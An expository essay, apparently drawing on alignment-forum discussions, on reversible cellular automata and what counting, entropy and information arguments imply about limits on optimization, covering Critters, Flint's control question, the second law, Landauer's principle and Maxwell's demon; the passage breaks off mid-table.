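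Under a reversible rule, the present configuration determines the initial state of every cell, so Margolus counts as many conserved quantities as there are cells. Reading them, however, usually requires running the whole automaton backwards. Reversibility doesn't guarantee a conserved quantity that, like energy, can be added up area by area. Toffoli and Margolus expect that finding such quantities for a given rule is about as hard as deciding whether the rule is reversible.

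Conservation doesn't imply reversibility either. Elementary rule 184, often called the traffic rule, is a standard example. Each live cell is a car on a one-lane road, and it moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty at the start of the step. Otherwise it waits. Cars never appear or vanish, so the rule conserves the live count. But these two roads, with empty cells on either side, have the same successor:

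| Before | After | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0101 | the front car moves and the rear car waits |
| 1010 | 0101 | both cars move |

The rule erases the difference between a traffic jam and free-flowing traffic while keeping every car.

### Why something always escapes from a collision

Altair's point about disappearing objects holds up better. In any reversible automaton where empty space stays empty, the only predecessor of the empty grid is itself, so a pattern can never die out completely.

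A stronger limit applies to colliding spaceships. Altair states it briefly, and Margolus argues that it holds in Critters. Suppose two spaceships approach each other on an infinite, otherwise empty grid, and after they collide, every live cell stays inside some fixed square of n cells forever.

1. The square has only 2ⁿ possible configurations, so the same configuration must occur at two different times, p steps apart. For a block rule, choose two times at which the same cuts come next.
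2. Equal configurations have equal predecessors. So the configurations one step before those two times are also equal, as are the ones before that, all the way back through the collision and beyond.
3. The entire history therefore repeats every p steps. It contains at most p different configurations, and all of them fit inside some finite area.
4. But the further back in time one goes before the collision, the farther apart the spaceships are. No finite area can hold their whole history, so the assumption was false.

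The proof requires only one spaceship, so it also rules out a reversible version of Life's eater. A spaceship can't hit a stationary object and leave only that object behind.

A participant in Hutton's forum thread *The Single Rotation Rule* gives a shorter version of the argument for debris that stands still or repeats. A stationary pattern's only predecessor is itself, so it can't have come from a collision. The same reasoning applies to a pattern that repeats every n steps, because it is stationary when viewed only at every nth step. Another participant adds that a collision can still produce a stationary object as long as spaceships also leave.

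The escape may take a long time. In the same thread, dmishin describes a spaceship that hit an indestructible bar under Single Rotation. Its fragments circled the bar, and the same kind of spaceship emerged after 6,784 steps.

The proof also doesn't establish what escapes, which could be a spaceship or, under some rules, the edge of an ever-growing mess. Margolus predicts more for Critters by using its conserved number of live cells. Two colliding gliders have eight live cells between them, and Margolus argues that the only moving objects eight cells can form are one or two gliders, so at least one glider must come out. Marotta later described slower eight-cell spaceships, which Margolus's argument overlooks. The conclusion still holds, because a lone spaceship can only have come from the same spaceship further back along its path, so two gliders can't merge into one larger spaceship.

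Gliders in Critters are much sturdier than those in Life, but showing this requires both reversibility and a conserved count. Margolus warns that some reversible rules very quickly turn a simple starting pattern into a random-looking one. In Critters, the conserved quantities and symmetries slow this down, which gives gliders and other structures time to form and interact.

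## What does reversibility forbid an optimizer to do?

Something always escapes from a collision in a reversible automaton, because the rule never maps two different configurations to the same one. This property also limits any machine built in such an automaton, and a simple counting argument gives the limits.

### Counting configurations on a finite grid

Take a grid of N two-state cells whose opposite edges join up. It has 2ᴺ configurations, and a reversible rule permutes them, because each has one successor and no two share one. Running the rule for any number of steps also permutes them. (For a block rule, count two ordinary steps as one, so that the same cuts apply every time.)

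If the grid could be in any of a thousand configurations now, it could be in exactly a thousand at any later time. The rule only rearranges the probabilities among configurations, as the permuting rule did on two cells, so the Shannon entropy of the whole grid never changes.

The same counting applies to targets. Suppose the aim is to bring the grid into a target set of configurations, such as those whose left half is empty. Under a reversible rule, exactly one starting configuration leads to each configuration in the target after t steps, so the number of starting configurations that are in the target at time t always equals the target's size. If one in a thousand of all configurations belongs to the target, then one in a thousand starting configurations will be in it after one step or after a million. Different starting configurations may succeed at different times, but the share in the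 target never grows. In Life the share can grow because different configurations can lead to the same one.

It follows that a configuration can enter a target only if another leaves it. If none leave, the successors of the target's members are all in the target. There are as many successors as members, so they fill the target, and no configuration outside can have a successor inside. This is why no interaction can create the indestructible squares of the billiard ball automaton and the Single Rotation rule. A finite reversible grid as a whole therefore can't have an attractor that draws in configurations from outside.

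### Every history is a loop

A finite grid has finitely many configurations, so it must eventually repeat one. Under a reversible rule, each configuration has only one predecessor, so we can trace any repeat back step by step to the start, as in the proof about colliding spaceships. The first configuration to repeat is therefore the starting one.

Life on a finite grid also ends in a loop, but it usually passes through other configurations first and never returns to them. This can't happen in a reversible automaton, where no configuration outside a loop can lead into it. Wolfram Science's *Emergence of reversibility* notes that any system is in some sense approximately reversible once it is on an attractor. On a finite Life grid the reversibility is exact, because two different configurations in a loop never lead to the same one.

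A reversible automaton can have many separate loops. Takesue (1989), in *Ergodic Properties and Thermodynamic Behavior of Elementary Reversible Cellular Automata*, studied 256 second-order rules on a ring of cells, in which each cell stores its present and previous states. In small rings, Takesue found many loops even among configurations with the same energy, a conserved quantity summed over the ring. Under the simplest of the 256 rules, every cell returns to its previous state. A ring of ten cells then has 1,048,576 configurations on 524,800 loops, none longer than two steps.

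Loops can also be extremely long. If a rule on a ten-by-ten grid behaved like a random permutation, the loop through a given configuration would contain, on average, about half of the 2¹⁰⁰ configurations. At a billion steps per second, going around it once would take about 20 trillion years.

### Does this rule out long-term optimization?

In the comments under *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, Altair claims that "no long-term optimization is possible" if the rule is reversible and the world has finitely many states, because the world will visit all accessible states equally often. This is true of any single loop, since each trip around it passes through every configuration once. If 3 percent of the loop's configurations belong to the target, the grid spends 3 percent of its time there. A machine might order the grid for a while, but the original disordered configuration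 must eventually return exactly.

Another commenter objected that an optimizer must have some choice of starting state, or it couldn't affect anything. The starting state determines which states are accessible, so the choice can affect the grid's long-term behaviour. This is also true. Under all three block rules from the previous section, a grid that starts empty stays empty. The rules conserve the number of live cells, so choosing that number at the start permanently excludes every configuration with a different number. On a four-by-four grid, this leaves at most 12,870 of the 65,536 configurations, which is how many have eight live cells.

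The disagreement is about who chooses the loop. Someone outside the grid can choose one by setting every cell at the start. A machine made of live cells can't, because its own cells are part of the starting configuration and the rule determines everything it does afterward. Even the outsider can't change the average over all starting configurations. On average, the share of time spent in the target equals the target's share of all configurations, so a loop that spends a larger share of its time there must be offset by others that spend less.

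The rule also doesn't restore the chosen state after a disturbance. If someone flips one cell of an empty grid under Single Rotation, the new live cell circles forever, whereas in Life it would die at the next step.

Altair's claim is about averages over a whole loop, so it doesn't rule out a machine that keeps a grid tidy for a very long time, if the loop is as long as the one in the ten-by-ten example.

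### Infinite grids

On an infinite grid, a history need not repeat, since a glider crossing empty space never comes back. We also can't compare sets of configurations by counting their members, because there are infinitely many configurations. Mathematicians instead use the uniform measure, which is the probability that a configuration belongs to the set if a fair coin decides the state of every cell. For example, the set of configurations with a particular pattern on ten particular cells has measure 1/1,024.

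*Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (Janzing, 2010) includes a short proof that every reversible automaton preserves this measure. For a block rule, all 16 possible blocks are equally likely in a randomly filled grid, and the blocks are independent. The table permutes the 16 blocks, so they remain equally likely and independent. Therefore, as on finite grids, the probability that a randomly filled grid is in a given target set is the same at every step.

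A weaker kind of recurrence also holds for a grid that starts out randomly filled. By a theorem of Poincaré, any finite region will, with probability 1, return to its starting pattern infinitely many times.

*Statistical Mechanics of Surjective Cellular Automata* (Kari and Taati, 2013) compares the preservation of the uniform measure to Liouville's theorem in mechanics, under which a set of possible states keeps its volume as the states evolve. The paper covers all automata in which every configuration has at least one predecessor. Some of these automata merge configurations, but on average they erase no information per cell. For example, suppose each cell in an infinite row becomes live if it differs from its right-hand neighbour, and dead otherwise. Flipping every cell leaves the result unchanged, so every configuration has two predecessors, and the rule erases one bit across the whole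 infinite row.

Kari and Taati show that every automaton in this class keeps the average entropy per cell constant if the starting distribution is the same everywhere on the grid. If each cell starts live with probability 0.1, for example, the entropy is about 0.47 bits per cell at the start and at every later step. Life isn't in the class because some of its configurations have no predecessor.

Some measure-preserving rules limit an optimizer more severely. In a later post, *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, Altair suggests that nobody can optimize the state of a system whose dynamics necessarily mix up all its states. Mixing has a precise meaning in mathematics. For any starting set A and target set B,

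probability of starting in A and being in B after t steps → μ(A) × μ(B) as t grows,

where μ is the uniform measure. Let A be the set of configurations in which some finite area holds a pattern that a designer has chosen. The formula implies that the chance of hitting the target approaches what it would have been if the designer had done nothing. Janzing also considers a weaker version, in which this holds on average over time.

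Not all reversible rules mix, however. In the billiard ball automaton, a designer could draw a picture in indestructible squares. No noise from outside could remove any of the squares, and the picture would stay in the area where the designer drew it.

### Can a small corner control the whole grid?

In Flint's control question, a designer sets every cell in one corner of a Life grid with 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. The corner is a square 10²⁰ cells wide. The designer can't see the other cells, which start out random. After 10⁶⁰ steps, the whole grid, not just the corner, should look as much as possible like a giant smiley face. Flint thought that one plausible way to do this might be to build an AI in the corner.

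No design could succeed in every environment. Richard Kennaway, a commenter, imagined the opposite corner holding the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees, with all other cells dead. The grid would then keep this symmetry forever, so it could never show a smiley face, which lacks it. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an equally capable agent elsewhere on the grid might be trying to draw a frowning face. Flint therefore amended the question to require success in at least 99 percent of random environments, and an appendix suggests that 1 percent might be enough.

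Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that the question changes if the laws are reversible, like those of physics. He wrote that the task "must be impossible on average" and that success would require an assumption about the environment, such as sparsity.

By the counting argument, the average chance of ending with a face is exactly the share of all configurations that look like one. The average is taken over everything the designer could put in the corner and every possible environment. But a designer would choose the best corner, so we need to know how much that choice can raise the chance.

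### How much the best design can achieve

Suppose the designer sets n of the N cells, and fair coin tosses decide the rest.

1. There are 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ equally likely starting configurations.
2. A reversible rule never merges them, so after any number of steps there are still 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ equally likely configurations.
3. If the grid is in the target with probability p, a share p of these configurations belongs to the target.

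The target must therefore satisfy

number of configurations in the target ≥ p × 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ.

If a designer sets four cells of a four-by-four grid, 4,096 equally likely starting configurations remain. Under any reversible rule, the chance of reaching one exact configuration of the whole grid is at most 1 in 4,096, no matter how long the rule runs.

Now suppose the target specifies the states of k cells and leaves the others free. It contains 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ configurations, so the bound becomes

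k ≤ n + log₂(1/p).

Setting four cells can therefore guarantee the states of at most four cells later. If the required success rate is only 50 percent, the limit is five. If it is 1 percent, as Flint's appendix suggests, the limit is ten, only six more than when success must be certain.

Extra time helps very little. If the face could appear at any of the 10⁶⁰ steps, instead of only at the last, success would be at most 10⁶⁰ times as likely. In the formula for k, this adds about 199 cells, while the corner contains 10⁴⁰.

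Janzing describes a similar idea in terms of free energy. The free energy needed to guarantee that the world is in a given set of configurations is −log₂ of the set's measure, so setting n cells takes n bits. A reversible rule preserves the measure, so no preparation can guarantee a later target that would require more free energy than the preparation itself.

### The numbers in Flint's question

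Flint's corner contains n = 10⁴⁰ of the grid's N = 10⁶⁰ cells. A completely random grid would have 10⁶⁰ bits of entropy. Setting the corner removes 10⁴⁰ of them, or one part in 10²⁰, and under a reversible rule nothing later can remove more.

To find out how good the face could be, compare the final grid with a fixed black-and-white image, cell by cell. A random grid would match the image in about half its cells. Let h(m) be the entropy of a single cell that is live with probability m. For any m above one half, the number of configurations that match the image in at least a share m of the cells is at most 2 to the power N × h(m). Combining this with the bound gives

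h(m) ≥ 1 − n/N − log₂(1/p)/N.

The last term is negligible on so large a grid, even if p is only 1 percent. If m is ½ + d, where d is small and positive, then h(m) is about 1 − 2.885d². The largest possible d therefore satisfies 2.885d² = 10⁻²⁰, which gives d ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻¹¹. The final grid can match the image in at most half its cells plus about 6 cells in every 10¹¹.

A recognizable picture would require control of a much larger part of the grid:

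| Share of cells that match the image | Smallest share of cells the designer must set |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even a 60 percent match would require setting about 3 × 10⁵⁸ cells, roughly three billion billion times as many as Flint allows.

On a grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, the limit for Flint's corner still allows about 6 × 10⁴⁹ matches beyond half, far more than the number of cells in the corner. A slight bias spread over so many cells lowers the grid's entropy by only a small fraction. Such a bias could in principle be measured. In a square 10¹² cells wide, the share of matching cells would typically vary by chance by about 5 in 10¹³, which is about a hundred times smaller than the bias. The limit therefore allows a face that is far too faint to see but that careful averaging would reveal, though it doesn't show that any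 rule or design could produce one.

### Environments that aren't random

These limits depend on the environment being uniformly random, a part of Flint's setup that another commenter, Donald Hobson, questioned. Hobson wrote that in a world that can't destroy information, a random state has maximum entropy, and that AI is possible in our universe only because the universe started with low entropy. Steiner also thought a controller would need a special low-entropy environment, as humans do.

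The commenter tailcalled replied that entropy probably isn't the key to the original question, since Life isn't reversible. The earlier figures support this. A random Life grid loses at least 0.81 bits per cell by the time it settles, even without a designer.

Under a reversible rule, the bound is much looser when the environment is sparse. If each cell outside the corner is live with probability 0.01, the environment has only about 0.08 bits of entropy per cell. Almost all the probability then falls on a tiny fraction of the possible configurations, and the bound allows a match of up to 99 percent. In general, if a small share d of the cells start out live at random, the bound allows a match of up to 1 − d.

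Janzing describes an infinite world that starts with half its cells blank and the other half random, like a cold region next to a hot one. On a finite grid that starts this way, the bound allows a match of up to about 89 percent.

The limit disappears if the designer knows the state of every cell in the environment, because there is then only one possible starting configuration and the counting argument doesn't exclude any final one. This is true even if the cells look completely random, as long as the designer knows the program that generated them.

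The designer must still find a pattern that works, and there may not be one. Under Critters, for instance, a grid with 1 percent of its cells live can only turn into a picture with 1 percent of its cells live. Hobson makes a similar point about physics, where conservation of electric charge makes some states unreachable.

If the environment is sparse but unknown, its entropy also has to end up somewhere on the grid. The post *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* concludes that in a reversible world, optimization can reduce only a subsystem's entropy. Ben, another commenter on Flint's essay, compares the materials a machine finds to fuel and canvas. The machine must scramble the fuel to order the canvas, so the same material usually can't serve as both.

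## Does entropy rise in a reversible automaton?

A reversible rule keeps the Shannon entropy of the whole grid constant, but in many reversible automata an ordered starting pattern soon becomes disordered. Shannon entropy measures uncertainty about the exact configuration. The disorder is reflected in the coarse-grained entropy, which depends on how many configurations look like the current one, and that number can change at every step.

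### Two blocks of 64 cells

In this example, the grid has 8 rows and 16 columns, and its opposite edges join up. The left and right blocks have 64 cells each, and the macrostate is the number of live cells in each block. The rule is reversible and keeps the total number of live cells at 64.

| Live cells on the left | Live cells on the right | Configurations | Coarse-grained entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
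| 64 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 63 | 1 | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| 48 | 16 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 98 bits |
| 32 | 32 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 121 bits |

Only one configuration has a full left block and an empty right one, while about 2¹²¹ have two half-full blocks, so a grid that goes from the first row of the table to the last gains 121 bits of coarse-grained entropy. Someone who knew the exact starting configuration and computed every step would still have no uncertainty about the grid's configuration.

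At most one of the 2¹²¹ half-full configurations can lead to the full-and-empty one after a given number of steps, because under a reversible rule exactly one configuration does. Smaller drops in entropy are also rare. There are 65 macrostates, and after a given number of steps, no more configurations can end up in a macrostate than it contains. If we pick a configuration at random from any macrostate, the chance that its coarse-grained entropy will be at least k bits lower after that many steps is therefore at most 65 × 2⁻ᵏ. For a drop of 20 bits, that is about 1 in 16,000.

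So entropy rarely falls from a randomly chosen configuration. It doesn't follow that it keeps rising from an ordered one. Critters gives a counterexample on this very grid. If every column is either all live or all dead, each two-by-two block simply swaps its two columns. The cuts shift at every step, so the contents of the odd columns keep moving right, one column per step, and those of the even columns keep moving left. If the left block starts full, the grid goes through these stages:

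| Step | Live on the left | Live on the right | Coarse-grained entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 48 | 16 | 98 bits |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 121 bits |
| 6 | 16 | 48 | 98 bits |
| 8 | 0 | 64 | 0 bits |

The entropy climbs to 121 bits at step 4 and returns to zero four steps later. At the peak, the grid is a set of stripes, but the macrostate records only how many cells are live in each block, so it doesn't distinguish the stripes from 2¹²¹ other arrangements. Under the billiard ball automaton or Single Rotation, the full block at the start would never change, because both rules leave side-by-side pairs alone.

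The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* describes something similar in a block automaton that simulates a gas. A compact group of particles bounces around a square box without breaking up, but the same group soon looks random if a single fixed cell is placed in the middle of the box as an obstacle.

### A second law for macrostates

A general second law needs an assumption about how macrostates follow one another. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, give a compact derivation for physical systems. For a finite automaton it goes like this:

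1. **Transition probabilities.** Let π(x) be the number of configurations in macrostate x, and let P(x→y) be the share of them whose successor is in macrostate y.
2. **Stationary measure.** The number of configurations that arrive in y is Σ π(x)P(x→y), summed over x. A reversible rule is one-to-one and onto, so this is exactly π(y), and a step leaves the sizes π unchanged.
3. **Dual probabilities.** Let Q(y→x) = π(x)P(x→y)/π(y). This is the share of y's configurations that came from x. By step 2, these shares add up to 1 for each y.
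4. **Entropy.** Let μ(x) be the probability of macrostate x before the step, and let ν(y) = Σ μ(x)P(x→y) be the probability of y after it. Give x the value log₂(π(x)/μ(x)) before the step, and y the value log₂(ν's counterpart), that is, log₂(π(y)/ν(y)), after it. The average of these values is the coarse-grained entropy, the Shannon entropy of the macrostates plus the average logarithm of their sizes.
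5. **The change.** Let Δ be the value after the step minus the value before it. Summing over all pairs x and y, the average of 2 to the power −Δ is

Σ μ(x)P(x→y) × π(x)ν(y)/(μ(x)π(y)) = Σ ν(y)Q(y→x) = 1.

6. **Jensen's inequality.** For any curve that bends upward, the average of the curve's values is at least its value at the average. The curve 2 to the power −Δ bends upward, so 1 is at least 2 to the power −(average Δ). The average Δ therefore can't be negative.

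If some macrostates have zero probability at the start, the sum in step 5 can only be smaller, and the conclusion stays the same.

Reversibility matters in step 2. In Life, many configurations lead to the empty grid, so the macrostate containing only that grid receives more configurations than it holds, and the coarse-grained entropy can fall on average. Ebtekar and Hutter (2024), in *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*, find it a bit ironic that entropy's irreversible growth follows from the reversibility of the underlying rule.

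### Where the derivation assumes that macrostates have no memory

For one step, the derivation needs only that the configurations within each macrostate start out equally likely. The same derivation applies to any number of steps taken together, because their combined map is still one-to-one and onto. So after such a start, the coarse-grained entropy can never fall below its initial value.

Entropy can still rise and then fall, as it does in the Critters example between steps 4 and 8. To show that it never falls from one step to the next, we must be able to use the same probabilities P at every step. That requires the next macrostate to depend only on the present one. This is the Markov property, the only assumption in the derivation that doesn't follow from reversibility and how the automaton starts.

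A world with four configurations shows how it can fail. The rule sends a to b₁, b₁ to b₂, b₂ to b₃, and b₃ back to a. Macrostate A contains only a, and macrostate B contains the other three. The world always goes from A to B, and one third of B's configurations lead to A.

| Step | Actual macrostate | Actual entropy | Entropy if macrostates had no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 bits | 0 bits |
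| 1 | B | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | B | 1.58 bits | 1.97 bits |
| 3 | B | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 4 | A | 0 bits | 2.00 bits |

The first step agrees with P, but the second doesn't, because the world is now certainly in b₁, while P assigns all three members of B equal probability. The exact configuration still records how long ago the world left A.

Daniel C's post on optimization presents reversibility as what allows macrostates to be approximately Markov. This example is reversible too, so reversibility isn't enough. Ebtekar and Hutter assume the Markov property and call it an open problem to determine when a grouping of states approximately has it. They also object that a proof relying only on a typical starting state "only works once", because later states are no longer typical of their macrostates.

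On a finite grid, the Markov property can't hold exactly unless each macrostate always leads to the same next one. Every configuration lies on a loop, so after L steps, where L is a common multiple of all the loop lengths, every configuration returns to itself. Suppose macrostate x can lead to either y or z. A grid that goes from x to y must be back in x after the remaining L − 1 steps. If the next macrostate depended only on the current one, a grid that started in y could reach x after L − 1 steps and then go to z. But it has to be in y after L steps. So the Markov property is at best a good approximation for a limited time.

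### Ebtekar's automata

In *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, Ebtekar (2021) avoids this obstacle by giving each cell unlimited hidden detail. Ebtekar builds on the baker's map, whose simplest version stretches a square like dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the two halves. This is reversible and preserves areas, but it quickly separates points that began close together.

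In binary, the map moves the first digit of a point's horizontal position to the front of its vertical position. The remaining horizontal digits move forward one place, and the existing vertical digits move back one. An observer who sees only the first horizontal digit sees a new digit at every step, and if the starting point is random, each digit is like a new coin toss.

Ebtekar treats these digits as dice rolls recorded in advance on an endless tape. For example, a walker on a line reads one roll of a four-sided die at each step. It moves left on a 0, stays on a 1 or 2, and moves right on a 3. Then the tape shifts by one place. If the tape begins 3, 1, 0, the walker goes from position 0 to 1, stays there, and returns to 0. The tape keeps the used rolls, so anyone can undo the steps by reading them in reverse order.

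An observer who sees only the walker sees a random walk. Uncertainty about the walker's position rises from 0 bits to 1.5 bits after one step and about 2.03 bits after two. The forward walk is memoryless because each die is new and independent of everything before it. When the walk runs backward, the walker meets the dice that already moved it, and they return it to its starting point.

Pierre Gaspard had already built a reversible system of this kind that imitates a random walk, and Altaner and Vollmer extended it to more general Markov processes in *A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics* (2012). Ebtekar turns the idea into an automaton. Each cell has several compartments and its own tape of dice. In the first half of a step, the contents of the compartments move to neighbouring cells. In the second half, each cell updates by itself, using its next die. The automaton is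 reversible if the update within a cell is.

Ebtekar proves several things about these automata:

- If the dice start out fair and independent, the visible part of the automaton follows fixed transition probabilities that are the same everywhere and at every step. For a reversible update that preserves a suitable measure, the second law then follows.
- The dice needn't be perfect. In the version without a spatial grid, any smoothly spread starting distribution will do, because its irregularities matter less and less as the tape shifts. The visible part approaches Markov behaviour at a rate that doesn't depend on the walker's rule, so if the rule mixes slowly enough, this happens long before entropy reaches its maximum.
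- Under the Resource Law, the amount by which a region's entropy falls short of its maximum can grow only if some of it flows in from outside. It can shrink without any outflow.
- Under the Memory Law, a region can gain information about a past event only if that information crosses its boundary.

The Resource Law is the most relevant to optimizers because it applies to a single region as well as to the whole world. But the proofs depend on the endless tapes, which give a cell infinitely many states, so these aren't cellular automata in the ordinary sense. The proofs show that an arrow of time can emerge from a reversible local rule and a special start, but not that it emerges in Critters.

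Ebtekar's later work with Marcus Hutter, from 2024, keeps the tapes but drops the uniform grid. In an automaton, influences spread from cell to cell at every step, so it is hard to isolate one system from another. The 2024 model lets the designer choose when systems interact. In its main example, a walker moves left, stays or moves right with equal probability. A second system then records the walker's position, and the walker takes another random step. The uncertainty about the walker's position is 1.58 bits after one step and about 2.20 bits after two.

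This history contains what Ebtekar and Hutter call "miracles" when it is run backward. The walker goes to exactly the position in the record, although the two systems aren't interacting, and then returns to its starting point. If new dice replace the used ones before the run is reversed, the miracles disappear. The walker takes two more random steps and can end up anywhere from −4 to 4. Ebtekar and Hutter say that definite conclusions about the real universe can't be drawn from their model.

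### Rules that never settle down

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram surveyed the second-order versions (marked with an R) of the 256 elementary rules. He reports that some of them quickly turn simple starting patterns into apparent randomness. Others, such as 0R and 90R, produce only fixed or repetitive patterns.

In rule 37R, a cell's next state is the opposite of its previous state if the cell and its two neighbours are currently 000, 010 or 101. Otherwise the cell returns to its previous state. Over a long run, the row keeps fluctuating between fairly ordered and fairly disordered states, and as far as Wolfram can tell, the rule doesn't follow the second law.

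The behaviour of rule 37R depends heavily on the starting pattern. In *Periods in rule 37R*, Wolfram starts from a row that was empty one step earlier. On a ring of 100 cells, a single live cell gives a cycle of 21 steps, three live cells in a row give a cycle of 292, and the pattern 100101 gives a cycle of 13,705,406. In Wolfram's note *Rule 37R*, another small pattern grows irregularly for 3,774 steps and then splits into two repeating structures.

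These loops are long, but each covers only a tiny fraction of the possible states. A ring of 100 cells has about 10⁶⁰ states, counting both the present and the previous row, and the run that Wolfram pictures repeats after 293,216,266 steps.

When Wolfram put a small random region into an otherwise regular row, the randomness lasted for a while and then gave way to a few simple repeating structures. He suggests that the row breaks up into parts that hardly affect one another for long periods, and that something similar may let living things stay organized. Because the rule is reversible, the differences between random regions must survive in the kinds, positions and timing of the structures that remain, even though disorder seems to clear itself up, as an optimizer would want.

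Wolfram judges 37R by how its patterns look. He doesn't define macrostates for it or measure their entropy, so some way of grouping the configurations might show a steadier trend in entropy. Still, 37R is good evidence that a reversible rule can produce complicated behaviour without an obvious drift towards disorder.

### The objection from recurrence

A finite reversible grid always returns to its starting configuration, so any coarse-grained entropy it has gained must eventually disappear. The second law therefore can't hold without exceptions on such a grid. It holds only for a limited time, though in a large system that time can be enormous. On the grid of two 64-cell blocks, a loop through every configuration with 64 live cells would have about 2.4 × 10³⁷ steps, which would take about 760 billion billion years at a billion steps per second.

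Small systems return much sooner. The Wolfram Institute essay describes a reversible block rule on a ring, in which two kinds of particle move and delay one another when they cross. On 30 cells, a solid blob of 17 particles broke up and re-formed after 155,150 steps. Halfway through, another blob of the same width formed and lasted for about 280 steps. On 80 cells, a similar blob broke up quickly and only small fluctuations followed.

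A long loop doesn't guarantee that entropy will rise. Even a rule that visits every possible state could begin with a very long series of orderly ones, as the essay points out. So we can use the loop's length to work out how long entropy could stay high, but we need the transition probabilities to know whether it will rise at all.

### The objection from reversed histories

If a reversible automaton can go from order to disorder, its inverse can go from disorder to order. In Critters, the inverse is nearly the same rule, so the rule itself doesn't favour a rise in entropy over a fall.

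The asymmetry comes from the derivation's assumption that configurations within each macrostate are equally likely at the beginning. A grid that is about to retrace its steps is a very unusual member of its macrostate. In Ebtekar's automata, the dice in such a grid match the visible state exactly. Replacing the dice with new ones would leave the future looking as plausible as before, but a backward run would no longer lead to the ordered past.

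Ebtekar also proves that, with fair dice at time 0, entropy rises from that moment towards both the future and the past. In the Wolfram Institute's simulations, too, a simple state in the middle of a run has random-looking states on both sides. For inhabitants on either side, the past is the direction of the simple state.

The Wolfram Institute gives a further reason why reversed histories don't turn up in practice. To prepare one, somebody would have to work out a long evolution backward, and for a complicated rule there may be no shortcut. This explains why it's hard to build a disordered grid that will become ordered, but it's a conjecture about computation, whereas the rarity of such grids follows from counting. Somebody outside a Critters grid can avoid this difficulty by reversing the rule, but an inhabitant would have to reset every relevant cell, including those that make up the inhabitant.

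### When inhabitants would face thermodynamics

Reversibility alone leaves all of this open. For its inhabitants to face something like thermodynamics, an automaton also needs the following:

- **A low-entropy start without hidden coordination.** A randomly filled grid is already at or near its maximum, so it has no arrow of time. An ordered start must also be a typical member of its macrostate.
- **Room to become disordered.** Conserved quantities and indestructible objects must leave a way from small macrostates to much larger ones.
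- **Macrostates that soon lose their memory.** The details that record the past must stop affecting the visible future, at least approximately and for as long as the inhabitants are around.
- **Enough time before equilibrium.** The grid must be large enough to put recurrence far off, and the rule must mix slowly enough to leave some order to use. The Wolfram Institute finds that rules that don't conserve particles can reach equilibrium faster.

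The third condition is the hardest to establish. For automata with finitely many states per cell, the evidence here comes from counting and simulations, and Ebtekar's proofs don't apply to them.

An optimizer in a world like 37R might therefore escape the steady drift towards disorder. It would still face the same limits on what a designer can guarantee from a random environment, because those limits depend only on reversibility.

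## How can a region be put in order when nothing can be erased?

In a reversible automaton, any disorder that a region loses must be accounted for elsewhere, and one equation does the accounting in every case. Let R be the region and E its environment, meaning all the other cells of a finite grid. The definition of mutual information rearranges to

H(R) + H(E) = H(R,E) + I(R;E).

A reversible rule keeps H(R,E), the entropy of the whole grid, constant. So the entropy changes of the region and the environment must add up to the change in their mutual information:

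change in H(R) + change in H(E) = change in I(R;E).

For an optimizer, another arrangement is more convenient:

fall in H(R) = rise in H(E) + fall in I(R;E).

A region can lose 5 bits of entropy if its environment gains 5, if the mutual information between them falls by 5, or through a mixture such as 3 and 2. If the region and environment start out independent, they have no mutual information to lose, so the environment must gain at least as many bits as the region loses. It gains more than the region loses if they end up correlated.

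Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), use this equation to work out how much a controller can do with the information it has. The equation also explains two famous results about heat and information.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of computer memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. In *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, Grochow and Wolpert trace the idea to Leo Szilard and Léon Brillouin.

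The principle follows from the equation when the region is the memory cell. If the cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 and the computer resets it to 0, the cell loses 1 bit. The surroundings are independent of its contents, so they must gain at least 1 bit. In physical units, one bit of entropy is k ln 2, or about 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

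A machine that resets a cell whose state is random in a reversible automaton must make other cells at least 1 bit more uncertain. This requirement doesn't depend on heat, so it holds even if nothing in the automaton corresponds to temperature.

Ebtekar and Hutter point out that a process can lose information about the past without releasing any heat, so the principle doesn't imply that every such loss releases heat. Suppose a memory cell holds a random bit, and a machine swaps it for a different random bit from outside. Nobody can now recover the old value from the cell, but the cell still has 1 bit of entropy, and the entropy of the surroundings hasn't changed. The heat released by erasure can also be recovered in principle. A memory can take up random bits from a warm body, which cools the body slightly, and give them back later, which warms it again. In 1973, Charles Bennett began to study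 how computers could use less energy by making more of their steps reversible.

### Maxwell's demon with two gates

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that seems to lower entropy without raising it anywhere else. In Daniel C's version, a wall with a small door divides a room full of gas. The demon opens the door whenever a particle approaches from the left and shuts it whenever one approaches from the right, until all the gas is on the right. But a particle now on the right may have started there or come through the door. Under reversible laws, these two histories must end in different states, so if the gas is the same in both, the demon's memory must differ.

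A two-cell model shows where the bit goes. One cell is the region, which holds a random bit, and the other is the demon's memory, which starts at 0. The demon uses controlled-NOT gates, each of which flips a target cell if a control cell is 1. This gate is the permuting rule from the earlier toy example, so it never merges two configurations.

1. **Copy.** The region is the control and the memory is the target. The memory changes from 0 to whatever the region holds.
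2. **Clear.** The memory is the control and the region is the target. If the region holds 1, so does the memory, and the gate flips the region to 0. If the region holds 0, nothing happens.

| Moment | Possible pairs (region, memory) | Region | Memory | Both together | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
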